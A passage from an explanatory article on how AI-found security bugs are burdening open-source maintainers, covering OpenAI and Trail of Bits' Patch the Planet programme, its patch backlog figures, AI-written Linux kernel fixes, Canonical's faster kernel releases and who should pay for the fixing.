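The new rules may save maintainers some reading, but somebody still has to write and check the fixes. OpenAI launched Patch the Planet in June to help with this work. Its main partner, Trail of Bits, says in *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) that the plan is to find the bugs before the flood of reports arrives, fix them with the maintainers and reduce the maintainers' burden in the long run. Two other companies, HackerOne and Calif, help sort findings, coordinate disclosure and look for more flaws.

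Maintainers apply to join, and those selected get a week of a Trail of Bits engineer's time. The engineer first asks what the project needs, then searches the code with OpenAI's models, checks each security finding by hand and writes patches. The maintainers decide which patches to accept. Early participants included Python, the Go programming language and cURL, a widely used program for transferring data.

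The offer gives maintainers labor and software, not wages. Trail of Bits assigned 25 engineers, about a fifth of its workforce, to a five-day opening sprint, according to *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*. OpenAI provides API credits, six-month ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, and conditional access to its code scanner, Codex Security. Fouad Matin of OpenAI said the company had subsidized 20 trillion tokens of scanner use (tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure usage). That figure includes scans of private code, so it overstates the help for open source.

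Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week, of which maintainers had accepted 37. Many of the accepted changes were new tests, security scanning or features that maintainers had wanted for some time, so the 37 is a poor measure of how many flaws were fixed. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote eight fixes themselves within hours of receiving the reports.

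Chris Hughes of Noma Security later noted that the program's public dashboard showed fewer than 25% of the flaws fixed. The figures for 5 November, from Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, agree:

| Stage | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, in 72 codebases | 2,055 | 100% |
| Still waiting for a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written but not yet accepted | 207 | 10% |
| Patch accepted into the project's code | 472 | 23% |

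A flaw counts as "fixed" here once the project has accepted a patch, even if users haven't installed it, so probably fewer than 23% of the flaws are gone from people's machines. Some of the issues may be ordinary bugs, and some may have been only days old.

The main problem seems to be missing patches rather than slow maintainers. Maintainers had accepted 70% of the patches that existed, but two-thirds of the issues had no patch, despite the program's promise of "patches, not just findings". Over about 20 weeks, maintainers had accepted roughly 24 patches a week. At that pace, fixing the other 1,583 issues would take well over a year, even if nobody found any more.

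The maintainers' comments on the program's website are glowing, but Trail of Bits presumably chose them, so the details are more useful than the praise. One maintainer, whose project had been audited for security the year before, received reports of nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Another found that the patches needed only "minor tweaks". A third expected to need "a while to get through them all", so even accurate reports can leave a project with a long backlog.

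As a cheaper kind of help, Trail of Bits also recommends that each project write a document listing the attacks it is meant to resist. Its engineers found that models rate everything as critical unless told otherwise, and that such a document can cut down false reports. The kernel developers have written one and ask people who report bugs to have their AI tools read it.

### Fixes written by AI

A report with a good fix attached takes less of a maintainer's time. In May, Torvalds told people who find bugs with AI to "create a patch too", GamingOnLinux reported. The reason given in the kernel's guide is that many AI tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it. A model that exaggerates the danger of a bug may still repair it correctly. The reporter has to test the fix before sending it.

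Fixes in BPF may now be outpacing new bug reports. Torvalds called this "lovely if true", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). He did not say how many of the fixes AI had written.

People still have to review these fixes, and Kroah-Hartman advised assuming that half of AI-written patches are wrong. Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at Arm, said such patches had gone from a weekly event to "half of what I see in review". In November he announced plans to stop reviewing most patches outside the areas he maintains. Trail of Bits has released a tool that checks whether an AI-written fix has broken something else, which may save reviewers some work.

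### Canonical's two-week cycle

An accepted fix doesn't reach Ubuntu users until Canonical includes it in an update. In September the company announced a two-week release cycle for its kernels, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Canonical blamed the growing number of CVEs on AI bug-hunting and on the kernel project's habit of assigning CVE numbers to almost any bug.

If fixes become ready at random times, they wait a week on average for the next release and two weeks at most, not counting testing. Attackers can read a public fix throughout that wait. Canonical therefore aims to offer a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure. The kernel's new rule could make this harder because Canonical may not immediately recognize which fixes are urgent. Under the rule, the full report goes privately to the kernel's maintainers, and the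 public commit message leaves out the exploit.

Frequent updates also mean more work for administrators, who have other software to look after. Microsoft, for example, fixed 206 flaws in June and 974 in September. A hospital that tests every update before installing it may skip some of Canonical's releases, leaving its machines no safer than before.

### Who should pay for the fixing

AI labs have a responsibility for the reports they send. OpenAI partly accepts this, since Matin said it wanted to "offset costs, whether it's tokens or people power". To illustrate with invented hours and pay, if maintainers needed two hours for each of the 948 Linux flaws and OpenAI paid them $100 an hour, the bill would be about $190,000, less than a sixth of what the search cost. At two working days per flaw, it would be about $1.5 million, more than the search cost. A company that has promised $1 billion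 in security credits could afford either sum.

But credits are a poor substitute for wages. They help maintainers who want to use the lab's products, and using them to scan more code produces more reports. It would also be hard to charge a lab for bugs that strangers find with its models, and even harder if those people use a free Chinese model on their own computers.

Companies that use open-source software have benefited from unpaid work for years, and many could afford to lend engineers, as Cloudflare and others did for PHP. But a fix helps a company's competitors as much as the company that paid for it, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Funding also tends to go to famous projects, while thousands of organizations might run the print program without knowing who maintains it.

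Governments could use taxes to pay for repairs to this neglected code, since almost everyone benefits from it. But governments are slow to approve spending, and one country's taxpayers would pay for repairs that the whole world uses. Some maintainers would also hesitate to tell a government about unfixed flaws that its intelligence agencies might want to exploit.

The fairest arrangement is probably for labs to pay for handling the bugs they report, and for companies that sell products containing open-source code to pay for most of the rest. Public money would then go to widely used projects that no company looks after. More money would not help the kernel quickly, because a new reviewer needs years to learn the code as well as someone like Stoakes.
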